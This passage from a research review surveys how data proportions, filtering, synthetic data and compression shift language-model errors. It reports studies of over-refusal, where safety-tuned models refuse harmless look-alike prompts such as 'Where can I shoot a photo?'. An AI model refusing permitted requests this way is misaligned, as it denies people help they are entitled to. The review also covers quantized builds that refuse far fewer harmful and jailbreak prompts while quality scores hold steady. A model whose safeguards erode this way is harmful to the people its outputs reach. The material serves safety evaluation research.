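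A toy problem in the same paper shows how class proportions produce a lean. Each example is a single number. Class 0 clusters tightly around −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and class 1 spreads around +1, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier only chooses a cutoff between them. With equal numbers of each class, the cutoff with the fewest errors misclassifies 4.8% of class 0 and 12.1% of class 1. It therefore assigns 53.7% of a balanced test set to class 0, so a model can lean toward the easier class even when the classes are the same size. The two error rates become equal, at 9.1%, when the training set contains the classes in proportion to their spread:

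$$\frac{N_0}{N_1} = \frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Removing half of class 0 at random moves the cutoff toward that class, which is an offset in the margin decomposition. It also raises the average error slightly, from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

It matters that the removal is random. Discarding the most typical examples, those near the center of each class, also takes more from the tighter class, but it hardly moves the cutoff because those examples lie away from it.

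Real networks have no single "spread" per class, so Vysogorets and colleagues use each class's error rate instead. If $d$ is the share of the whole dataset to keep and $r_k$ is the recall of class $k$ on separate validation data, the share of class $k$ to keep is

$$d_k = \frac{d\,(1-r_k)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the average error rate, weighted by class size. Take two classes of 100 images with recalls of 90% and 60%, and keep half the data. Then $Z = 0.25$, and the quotas are 20 images from the first class and 80 from the second.

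Removing half of CIFAR-100 in this way raised accuracy on the worst class from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than 6 points. The lower average means that the stronger classes lost accuracy. Training on the full dataset with a loss that gave weak classes more weight raised accuracy on the worst class by only 5.7 points. The quotas also helped on deliberately imbalanced data and on the waterbird images that Sagawa and colleagues used.

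Both papers report how accurate the networks are on each class, without saying which wrong labels they give.

### When rare classes become indistinguishable

*Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to showing where the errors go. The last layer of a classifier holds one list of weights, $w_k$, for each class. The network turns an image into a list of features, $h$, and the score of class $k$ is the product $w_k \cdot h$. When the classes are balanced and training runs long enough, the weight lists, treated as vectors, point as far apart as possible.

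To study imbalance, Fang and colleagues replaced everything below the last layer with features that the optimizer could set to any values within a size limit. They divided the classes into common and rare ones and let $R$ be the ratio of examples in a common class to examples in a rare one. As $R$ grew, the weight lists of the rare classes moved closer together, and past a threshold they coincided. All rare classes then receive the same score for any image, so the network can't tell them apart. Fang and colleagues call this **minority collapse**. It happens because the common classes account for most of the loss and the weights are limited in size, so the loss is lowest when the network uses its weights to separate the common classes from each other. They proved that the rare classes' lists converge as $R$ goes to infinity, and found the finite thresholds by solving the model numerically.

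Real networks collapsed too, though sometimes only at extreme ratios. A ResNet-18 trained on seven common and three rare classes collapsed at 3,000 to 1 on small pictures of clothing and at 5,000 to 1 on CIFAR-10. The natural datasets that Fang and colleagues mention include one with a ratio of about 8 to 1 and another with a ratio of more than 100 to 1. Penalizing large weights more strongly during training lowers the ratio at which collapse occurs, and even before the network collapses, the rare classes are closer together than the common ones.

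Another experiment kept each rare CIFAR-10 class at five training images and increased each common class from 5 images to 5,000. Accuracy on the rare classes fell, in some cases below the 10% expected from random guessing, because the networks labelled many rare images as common classes. The constant-answer theory predicts this bias toward the majority, which here came only from the change in class proportions. Removing data at random leaves $R$ roughly unchanged, but removing it by a difficulty score raises $R$ when the score thins out certain classes.

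### Fewer or more safety examples

In safety fine-tuning, the "classes" are refusing and complying, and a developer chooses how many examples of each to include. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus 0, 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. They took the unsafe requests from an existing collection and had GPT-3.5 write the replies, most of which were refusals.

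When the training data contained no safety examples, 44 of the first 50 replies to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. General ability hardly changed. For instance, accuracy on a test of yes-or-no questions was 77.16% with no safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000.

Training on safety examples also led to over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues tested 50 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", and the model trained on 2,000 safety examples responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of them. They suspect that the model learned to react to alarming words because its training data contained too few harmless prompts of this kind. Larger models and models with other architectures showed similar patterns of harmfulness.

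The same curve, read in reverse, shows what happens when a developer removes safety data. The model refuses fewer harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. Random reversals would only pull the refusal rate toward 50%, so they can't explain why a model trained without safety examples refused at most 6 of 50 malicious instructions. Removing the data shifts the model toward compliance, which is the default for a model trained only on general instructions.

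Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, varied the amount of general instruction data in the safety training of a small Brazilian Portuguese model, while keeping the same 1,539 refusals and 280 examples of helpful replies to benign requests. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| General data in the mix | Harmful prompts refused (of 16) | Harmless prompts refused (of 34) |
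|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 11 |
| 30% | 16 | 5 |
| 40% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 15 | 4 |

Over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9% as the share of general data rose from 10% to 50%, although the number of refusals in the training data stayed the same. The rise at 60% comes from two prompts, and each row is a single training run, so it may well be chance. The larger mixes also gave the model more training in total, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the changed proportions. In a later test on more prompts, a model trained with 48.3% general data refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones, which supports the results for the middle of the range.

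Neither the number nor the share of refusals in one study's training mix predicts over-refusal in another. Bianchi and colleagues' mix with 2,000 safety examples was 9% safety data, and the model trained on it showed exaggerated caution on over half of the look-alike prompts. In the 50% row above, refusals made up 42% of the mix and over-refusal was 5.9%. The two studies used different test prompts, and Menezes and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. They also included helpful replies to requests that a cautious model might refuse. In an earlier comparison, adding more of these replies coincided with a drop in over-refusal from 23.5% to 11.8%.

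Other recent experiments have varied these borderline examples and the wording of refusals:

- *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) combined 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples with 600 to 1,400 examples aimed at over-refusal, and found the best balance at 1,200 of each.
- *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples. At every size, models that learned only the reasons for declining made fewer false refusals than models that also learned a stock refusal statement.
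- *Safety for Whom?* (2026) adds 18 types of harmless look-alike prompts to the training data, including figurative language and historical questions, so that models rely less on surface cues.

The choice of harmful requests in the data also matters. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, mixed safety examples into ordinary fine-tuning data to keep the fine-tuning from weakening chat models' refusals. Randomly chosen examples had inconsistent effects and sometimes made the problem worse. Requests that the model had previously answered unsafely worked better than requests it already refused, even when both were paired with the same stock refusal. With 1% safety data added, attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 59.23% of the time when the examples were random and 13.70% when they were selected to fill the gaps in the model's refusals. A developer who trims a safety dataset by removing the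 requests that the model fails to refuse could therefore lose most of its benefit.

### Topics filtered out of pretraining

Filtering pretraining data is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous information, whereas removing refusals from fine-tuning leaves it able to give dangerous answers. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The strongest filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a biology blocklist, or 8.42% of pretraining documents. The models' general abilities did not visibly suffer.

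A filtered model's answers depend partly on the question format. On the original multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, always picking the longest option scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models scored at about chance on it. Tampering with the models' internal activations raised their scores on the multiple-choice version but not on the other, and the researchers suspect that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions. If so, a filtered model's guesses could lean toward a cue such as length, though the paper doesn't report which options the models chose.

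The filtered models resisted relearning hazardous biology during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject, much better than models protected only by later safety training. But they could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the relevant facts. These models had no chat training, so the experiment can't show whether they would decline to answer.

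In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) looked at free-form answers. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous topic. One method removed whole documents. The others worked on individual tokens, either hiding medical tokens from the model or letting it read them without learning to predict them. On two medical exams, filtered models scored around chance.

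The token-filtered models' answers to common health questions were 10 to 20 times less correct than the unfiltered model's, and three to four times less relevant and coherent. Some answers kept repeating the same word. Others were fluent but wrong. One model wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria, and another listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. The models had learned to chat, so they still produced text in the form of an answer, and losing the knowledge did not by itself lead to answers that acknowledged the gap.

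Asking a model to admit uncertainty may not help either. Menezes and colleagues told an early version of their model, which knew little, to say when it was unsure. It still gave a false answer to all four test questions, though usually a different one from before. This is a tiny test of one small model, but it fits Kang and colleagues' finding that models admit ignorance on unfamiliar questions when their fine-tuning data has taught them to.

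Rathi and Radford then trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary instructions. The model trained without any medical tokens refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and its other refusals did not rise notably. The model that received medical tokens as input but was not trained to predict them refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions.

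Rathi and Radford explain the good result by arguing that refusal training only required the model to make a coarse distinction between familiar and unfamiliar tokens. The filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to teach them to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other. The distinction also may not extend to toxic language, which consists of familiar words in a harmful context. Rathi and Radford cite earlier studies in which models that saw less toxic text were harder to train to refuse toxic requests.

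*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer that combined both steps by filtering pretraining text and then giving the model separate safety training. Filtering also has side effects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of its target material at a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it removed was something else. Filtered models may also fail by losing related harmless knowledge. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models lost a little biology along with the medicine.

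Filtering works less well against a broad kind of behavior than against specific facts. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators on data from which a filter had removed all images it judged unsafe, and 16.6% of their output was still unsafe. The figure was 23.1% when the training data was filtered photographs from the web. Further training on only safe images raised the 16.6% to 25.3%, a larger increase than in models whose pretraining data had included unsafe images.

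### Generated text in place of real text

A developer can also lose rare content without selecting or filtering anything, by training a new model on text that an older one generated. If each generation of models learns from the previous one's output, the result is **model collapse**, which Shumailov and colleagues (2024) brought to wide attention. According to the summary in *A Tale of Tails* (2024), they attribute it to finite samples, which miss unlikely content, and to limited model capacity, which prevents a model from representing the true distribution exactly.

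*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the sampling problem with a die. If ten rolls include no 2, which happens about 16% of the time, a new die whose probabilities match those rolls can never land on 2, and neither can any later die made from the new die's rolls.

The same arithmetic explains why rare content is lost first. In a sample of 1,000 words, a word that makes up 1% of the text has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being absent, while a word that makes up 0.1% has a 37% chance. Random sampling doesn't favor common words, since every word keeps its frequency on average. But losses are permanent, because a word's frequency can recover from any value except zero.

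A second effect does favor common content from the start. Programs that generate text often choose the most likely continuations instead of sampling from the model's full range of probabilities. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that this would over-represent typical text even if the model were perfect. According to *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025), information about rare content disappears first over successive generations, and eventually the output has very little variety. More common content replaces the rare content that is lost.

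These results assume that generated text replaces real text. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves, for a statistical model of language, that collapse is unavoidable with generated data alone but can be avoided if the generated share stays below a limit, which the paper estimates. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that collapse can be avoided when generated data accumulates alongside real data. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) also describes keeping a fraction of the original data as a simple remedy.

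A small calculation shows why this works and where it may fall short. Let $p$ be the true frequency of a rare phrase, $f$ its frequency in the current training data, and $\lambda$ the share of real text in each new mix. If the model reproduces its training data faithfully, the next frequency is on average

$$f' = \lambda p + (1-\lambda) f.$$

Even if the phrase has vanished ($f = 0$), real text brings it back, and its frequency climbs toward $p$. Now suppose the generating program halves the frequency of rare phrases each time. The frequency then settles at $2\lambda p/(1+\lambda)$, which is 67% of the true value when half the mix is real and 18% when a tenth is. Under these assumptions, a little real text keeps rare content from disappearing but does not keep it at its true frequency.

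## Before-and-after tests of facts, word choice and stereotypes in compressed language models

A compressed model may lose facts that the original model learned, whereas a model trained on filtered or generated text may never learn some rare facts at all. The long-tail theory predicts that compression will remove rare facts first, and some of the other theories predict that common answers will replace the correct ones. Before-and-after tests only partly support these predictions.

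### Well-known facts and rare ones

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested three chat models with 8 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They compressed each model with 11 methods, of which four quantize the weights, five prune individual weights and two delete whole layers. They ran most methods at several strengths, which gave 35 settings per model and 105 in total.

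Their main test was PopQA, a set of about 14,000 short factual questions. They sorted the questions by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page and divided them into three equal groups: head (well-known subjects), middle and tail (obscure subjects). The originals were much more accurate on the head, so Wu and colleagues compared each group with its own starting point. The **retention rate** of a group $g$ is

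$$r_g = \frac{\text{copy's accuracy on } g}{\text{original's accuracy on } g},$$

and the **relative retention shift** is

$$RS_g = (r_g - r) \times 100,$$

where $r$ is the same ratio for all questions together. If a copy keeps 60% of its accuracy on the head and 65% overall, the head's shift is −5 points.

The head remained the most accurate group in most settings that left the model usable, but it usually lost a larger share of its accuracy than the tail did. The table shows how often each pattern occurred in the 105 settings, on PopQA and on a second benchmark, Head-to-Tail, with 18,171 questions about films, books, academic publications and general subjects.

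| Pattern | PopQA | Head-to-Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Tail keeps a larger share of its accuracy than the model overall | 104 | 93 |
| Head keeps a smaller share than the model overall | 92 | 49 |
| Tail keeps a larger share than the head | 104 | 82 |
| Copy loses more of the original's right answers on the head than on the tail | 93 | 48 |

The size of the shift depended on the method. On PopQA, three of the four quantization methods produced shifts of at most 5.3 points at 4 bits. Pruning half of the weights produced shifts of +16.5 to +28.4 points for the tail and −1.3 to −13.8 for the head. With ShortGPT, which deletes layers, the gap between tail and head reached 52.7 points for Gemma. The gap was widest with 10 to 15% of the layers deleted and narrowed at 25%, by which point accuracy had fallen much further in every group.

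### Lucky guesses on rare facts

If compression barely lowers accuracy on questions about obscure subjects, the original model may have had little information about them to lose. A reply counts as correct on PopQA if it contains an accepted answer anywhere, so a model can sometimes name an obscure village's country correctly without having any information about the village. Compression may destroy a model's knowledge and leave its ability to make such guesses intact.

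Llama's original accuracy on PopQA was 26%, with accuracy on the head about 30 points higher than on the middle or tail. With groups of equal size, that means about 46% on the head and about 16% each on the middle and tail. If lucky guesses supply 8 points in every group and compression destroys half of the real knowledge, accuracy on the head falls from 38 + 8 = 46% to 19 + 8 = 27%, a retention rate of 59%. Accuracy on the tail falls from 8 + 8 = 16% to 4 + 8 = 12%, a retention rate of 75%. The tail therefore appears much better preserved, even though the compressed model has lost the same share of its knowledge in both groups.

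The middle group often holds up worse than the tail, although its starting accuracy was about as low, so this may not be the whole explanation. When Wu and colleagues used ShortGPT to remove 5% of Llama's layers, the copy lost 19.1% of the original's right answers on the tail but 38 to 40% on the middle and the head. With AQLM, the remaining quantization method, the 4-bit copy of Llama had a shift of +22.0 points on the tail and −15.3 on the middle. Guessing could still explain these results if it were much easier on the tail than on the middle, for example because more of the tail's questions had predictable answers.

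The second benchmark gives more support to the guessing explanation. A group's retention rate can be written as

$$r_g = 1 - L_g + n_g,$$

where $L_g$ is the share of the original's right answers that the copy loses, and $n_g$ is the number of newly right answers divided by the number that the original got right. On Head-to-Tail, the tail had the better retention rate in 82 settings, but the head had the higher loss rate in only 48. In at least 34 settings, then, the tail's advantage must have come from newly right answers (assuming that both counts use essentially the same questions). Compression adds no facts to a model, so many of these were probably lucky guesses or answers that the original had narrowly missed.

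Lucky guesses therefore probably account for part of the tail's advantage on Head-to-Tail, but PopQA needs a further explanation. One possibility is selection, since the original model got only about one tail question in six right, and the rare facts it did learn may be unusually well stored. A direct test for lucky guesses would replace the subjects with invented names to find the model's usual answer to each kind of question, then count how often that answer is right in each group. Wu and colleagues don't report such a control.

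Other experiments found greater losses on rare items. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) quantized only the lookup tables that some language models use alongside their ordinary weights. Among PopQA questions that the original Qwen model answered correctly, new errors were more common for less popular subjects (coefficient −0.43, interval −0.71 to −0.12). Because the analysis includes only those questions, newly right answers cannot affect the result. The result doesn't directly contradict Wu and colleagues' findings, because a lookup table may store facts differently from the rest of a network.

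### Confidence in lost facts

Even mild compression replaced many right answers with wrong ones. On PopQA, the 4-bit GPTQ copy of Llama missed 22.3% of the questions the original had answered correctly, and the copy with 5% of its layers removed missed 35.0%.

Wu and colleagues then measured the copies' confidence in these new errors. They took the geometric mean of the probabilities a copy gave to the tokens in its answer, and used a fifth of the questions to convert this score into an estimated chance that the answer was right. For the 4-bit GPTQ copy of Llama, median confidence in newly wrong answers was 0.50 on the tail, 0.56 on the middle and 0.60 on the head, so a user could not have picked out the lost facts by looking for very low confidence.

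This doesn't show that compression makes models overconfident, because after the conversion about 60% of answers with a confidence of 0.60 should be right, and the lost facts can be among the other 40%. The higher confidence on the head isn't a general rule either, since it appeared in only 55 of 105 settings on PopQA, though in 78 on Head-to-Tail. Very low confidence sometimes appeared only once the model had become useless. The 2-bit GPTQ copy of Llama had a median confidence of about 0.03, but it had already lost 97.3% of the original's right answers. Another 2-bit copy, made with OmniQuant, kept a confidence of about 0.4 even though it also had almost no accuracy left.

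These measurements cover how often the compressed models were wrong and how confident they were, but not whether their wrong answers tended to be common names or places.

### From near misses to "the"

In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the right answer to a factual question when a compressed model no longer gives it. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 39 kinds of fact, using prompts phrased so that the next token should be the answer, and ranked every token in the vocabulary by the probability the model assigned it.

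At 4 bits, accuracy fell gradually. The right answer dropped in the ranking but typically stayed in the top five. Zhou and colleagues call this **signal degradation**. The model still processes the question in much the same way, but rounding errors accumulate until another candidate ranks above the right one. At 2 bits, the right answer fell to a rank in the thousands and accuracy dropped to zero. The model produced very frequent tokens such as "the" or a full stop. Zhou and colleagues call this **computation collapse** because the parts of the network that retrieve the fact no longer work.

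The frequent words at 2 bits are the clearest case of a default answer, and they resemble the reversion to a constant answer that Kang and colleagues found for unfamiliar inputs. But a collapsed copy need not revert to the best constant answer. Wu and colleagues found that perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, rose from 7.1 for the original Llama to about 94,000 for a 2-bit copy made with AWQ. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so this copy predicted text hardly better than a uniform guess. A model that always gave each token a probability equal to its ordinary frequency, regardless of the text, would do far better.

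The number of bits alone doesn't determine which kind of failure occurs, since not every 2-bit copy collapses. The 2-bit AQLM copy of Llama kept 12.3% accuracy on PopQA, about half of the original's, while 2-bit copies made with the other three methods scored at most 1.9%.

Before a model collapses, it can keep using rare words that it can no longer define. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found this in small, heavily quantized models, where the loss was concentrated among low-frequency words. Judging such a model by the words it uses would miss the damage. A larger tokenizer vocabulary, which should split fewer rare words into pieces, did not preserve a model's ability to define words.

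Rounding can also make a token impossible to choose. If it makes the output layer's weights for two tokens identical, their scores always tie, and neither can be the single top choice. This is a small-scale version of the minority collapse that Fang and colleagues described. *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found such identical weights even at 8 bits, when a single step size covered the whole output layer. The practical effect seems small, since Wikipedia articles in 34 languages never required any of the tokens that Qwen2.5-0.5B had lost this way.

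### Skipped steps and heavily trained models

Compression may also change the kinds of mistakes a model makes in multi-step reasoning. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026) asked five models to write out their reasoning on 2,000 questions in arithmetic, logic, science and general knowledge. A larger model then sorted the answers by type of failure. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits lowered accuracy by at most 3.1 points. But for the smallest model, Llama 3.2-3B, the share of wrong answers that skipped necessary steps rose from 44% to 78%. The share in which an early mistake spread through otherwise sound reasoning fell from 15.8% to 0.2%.

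Oladri and colleagues conclude that the quantized model was less able to sustain a chain of steps. If so, its errors did have a direction, toward jumping to an answer. However, there are several reasons for caution:

- A second judging model agreed with the first on 80.6% of the answers labelled as skipping steps, but on none of those labelled as spreading an early mistake. The fall from 15.8% to 0.2% is therefore weak evidence.
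- Among all the small model's answers, the share that were correct but had incomplete reasoning *fell* from 32.0% to 19.2%. A general habit of skipping steps should have raised it.
- For Llama 3.1-8B, that share fell from 29.9% to 13.8% between the 32-bit and 16-bit versions, and then hardly changed at 4 bits. Going from 32 to 16 bits normally alters a model's output very little, so something other than compression may have affected the labels.
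- The paper's example of a wrong answer with a skipped step gives 150 miles as the distance covered in 2.5 hours at 60 miles per hour, which is correct.

The evidence on which models suffer most is stronger. Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, quantized more than 1,500 saved versions of models, mostly from the Pythia family, whose developers had kept copies from throughout training. They measured how much quantization increased the loss on ordinary text and fitted the formula

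$$\Delta\text{loss} = 0.017\,\frac{D^{0.5251}}{N^{0.2261}\,P^{5.4967}},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $N$ is the number of parameters (excluding those that represent individual tokens) and $P$ is the number of bits. Ten times as much training text multiplies the damage by about 3.4, while ten times as many parameters divides it by about 1.7. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies it by about 4.9.

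Ouyang and colleagues' explanation is that a model's weights change a lot early in training, so the model must tolerate imprecise values. Later training makes finer adjustments, which rounding can wipe out. Small models trained on a lot of text, which many people run on their phones, are therefore the most exposed. The same form of equation also fitted Llama and Qwen models. Their forecast of severe damage at 2 and 3 bits for models trained on 100 trillion tokens is less certain, because their Pythia experiments stopped at about 206 billion tokens. The formula predicts only the average damage, not which facts or answers change.

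### Stereotypes that cancel in the average

Stereotype tests are better at showing which way a model's answers shift after compression, because they usually compare a stereotyped answer with a specific alternative. Their average scores can still hide shifts in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues used WinoBias, whose sentences link an occupation to "he" or "she", and counted how often a model preferred the stereotypical pronoun. In a 3-bit copy of Llama, this preference rose by about 6 points in the male group and fell by about 4 in the female group, so the overall score hardly moved. In a copy without 15% of its layers, the changes were about +7 and −9 points.

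A single shift toward "he" could produce this pattern. Choosing "he" more often raises the stereotype score for occupations associated with men, such as sheriff, and lowers it for those associated with women, such as secretary. If the groups are equal in size, changes of +6 and −4 amount to a net shift of 5 points toward "he", but they largely cancel in the average stereotype score, which rises by only 1 point. The second pair amounts to a shift of 8 points.

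That lean was not general, however. When Wu and colleagues pruned half of the weights in Qwen, the stereotypical preference fell by about 50 points both for sheriffs, in the male group, and for clerks, in the female group. In another pruned model, the score for "secretary" fell from 71.9% to 18.8% (interval for the change −77.7 to −14.1 points), while the overall score fell by only 2.2 points. These are among the largest changes in a long list of occupations and settings, so some of their size is due to selection.

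Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared 10 models with five quantized copies of each on 13 sets of questions. In one set, 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. Uncertain answers from the original model were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones, as the margin theories predict. After correction for the number of tests, 11.4% of the changes in overall scores were significant, and these were about equally likely to increase or reduce bias.

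Results for particular groups did not carry over from one model to another. In the quantized copies of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased answers became 10.3 points less common for questions about short people and 7 points more common for questions about men. Across all models, the changes were −1.1 and +1.6 points. The largest shifts for these two groups, −14.1 and +18.6 points, came from copies of two different models. A developer could measure such shifts in a particular copy but could not use these results to predict their direction beforehand.

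Some studies examine only the answers that were unbiased before compression. According to a summary by Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) found that 3-bit quantization turned 6 to 21% of previously unbiased answers stereotypical. Random changes would also turn some unbiased answers stereotypical, so the figure doesn't show a net shift unless the biased answers that became unbiased are counted too.

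### Open-ended answers and the build that people use

Multiple-choice tests and simple refusal tests may miss stereotypes that appear unprompted in a model's longer answers. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) describes tests in eight languages that used everyday requests, such as how to deal with tenants behind on rent, some of them students and some middle-aged. Across compression levels, a judging model found stereotypes in about 24 to 27% of the answers, while the usual safety tests detected little change.

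Those figures do not establish that compression caused the stereotypes. Ferrara acknowledged that a rise with compression was "the less certain claim" and that it depended on which model judged the answers. In a later version of the research, *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026), the uncompressed Qwen3.6-27B already endorsed stereotypes in 27.1% or 29.5% of its answers to the same kind of request, depending on the judge.

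The later work, from November, compared builds of Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B with their originals. It also included Bonsai-27B, a 1-bit model that its developer had trained starting from Qwen. Besides the everyday requests, Ferrara used 160 prompts that asked the model to continue an article with a stereotyped opening. The uncompressed Qwen challenged, corrected or declined to continue the stereotype in 85.6% of its answers, and the uncompressed Gemma did so in 63.4%. This rebuttal rate changed by −1.1 to +4.4 points in builds with at least 4.0 bits per weight and fell sharply in builds with 2.8 bits or fewer. The table gives changes in percentage points, with Claude as the judge unless stated otherwise.

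| Build | Bits per weight | Rebuttals | Endorsements (Claude / Gemini as judge) | Answers that only repeated the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.79 | −24.8 | −0.1 / −0.6 | 26% |
| Qwen | 2.27 | −53.7 | +0.3 / −7.5 | 53% |
| Gemma | 2.22 | −27.6 | +16.9 / +5.0 | 0.1% |
| Bonsai (from Qwen) | 1.13 | −28.4 | +20.4 / +17.4 | 6% |

All four builds rebutted stereotypes less often, but they differed in what they wrote instead. The Qwen builds often repeated the opening and stopped, whereas Gemma and Bonsai more often continued the article in the same spirit. The replacements also varied by type of prompt. On the everyday requests, Bonsai's endorsements rose by only 1.8 points, because it mostly replaced rebuttals with answers that complied without asserting the stereotype.

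The fall in rebuttals is better supported than the rise in endorsements. Both judges found a large rise in endorsements for Bonsai, but they disagreed by a factor of three for Gemma. The rebuttal rates are still only approximate, because a person who checked 80 of the answers agreed with only about 61% of Claude's rebuttal labels. Ferrara tested no build between 2.79 and 4.01 bits, so it is unclear where in that range the decline in rebuttals begins. Standard refusal tests barely detected the decline in Qwen and Bonsai.

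In the August article, Ferrara proposes that developers evaluate the build that users receive, record its precision and configuration, and include long open-ended answers in more than one language. The November results support testing low-bit builds this way, although Ferrara found no comparable problem at 4 bits or above. The results also correct the article's claim that build labels understate compression. Ferrara measured the model files and found that the labels overstated it. The two "3-bit" builds used 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight, because some parts of a model stay at higher precision.

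*QuantiBias* adds rules for such tests. Evaluators should compare each build with its own original, report the measured number of bits, and count answers that only repeat the prompt separately. Before Ferrara introduced the last rule, Claude had labelled 134 repeated openings as endorsements, so stereotypes supplied by the test were attributed to the compressed models. Evaluators should also keep the judge fixed. When Gemini rescored 75 answers that it had labelled as endorsements a day earlier, 24 of the labels changed, probably because the software used to run Gemini had updated itself in the meantime.

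## Before-and-after tests of refusal in compressed chat models

Compression could make a chat model refuse less often, refuse more often, or get worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In the last case, it would refuse fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. Most audits use only harmful requests, so they can't show whether a drop in refusals means that the model refuses less often in general or that it has become worse at telling the two kinds of request apart.

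The first audits disagreed on the direction of the effect. Kaya lists *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues, 2024) among the audits whose results differed in direction between models and methods. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) cites two more studies from 2024. Belkhiter and colleagues found that quantized models resisted complex jailbreaks better than the originals, while Li and colleagues found no clear link between quantization and robustness to adversarial inputs.

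### Good quality scores, few refusals

Developers often check a quantized model's quality first and test its safety later or not at all. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined whether good quality scores justify skipping the safety tests.

The study covers 51 combinations of model and format. The six models have between 1.2 and 7.6 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Mistral families. Forty combinations use GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. GGUF's precision levels range from 16 bits per weight down to about 2.5 (Q2_K). Five combinations use AWQ, which protects the weights that matter most for typical inputs. Six use GPTQ, which rounds weights one after another and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. AWQ and GPTQ both store about 4 bits per weight. Six of the 51 combinations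 are baselines, and the other 45 are compressed builds. For the two largest models, the baseline is an 8-bit copy.

Each build received 735 prompts testing output quality, such as summarization and coding tasks, and 220 harmful prompts (100 direct requests and 120 jailbreaks). The main quality measure was BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of generated and reference texts. Kadadekar defines a **hidden-danger** build as one whose BERTScore changed by no more than 2 points while its refusals of harmful prompts fell by at least 10 points. Nine builds met this definition. A tenth, Mistral's Q2_K build, narrowly missed it because its BERTScore fell by 2.12 points.

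| Model | Build | BERTScore (points) | Refusals of harmful prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
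| Mistral-7B (near miss) | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds are in the hidden-danger group. The other four, all made from Qwen models, also refused less often, by 14 to 48 points. In the two smaller ones, quality collapsed along with refusal, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

At the popular GGUF level Q4_K_M, which stores about 4.85 bits per weight, refusal as labelled by a judging model changed by no more than 2.7 points in any of the six models. The largest change was 8.2 points at the next level down, Q3_K_S, and 16.4 points at Q2_K. AWQ and GPTQ did much worse than Q4_K_M, and the small difference in bits can't explain why. According to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), which covers the same builds, even Q3_K_S, with only 3.5 bits, kept more refusals than AWQ or GPTQ in every model.

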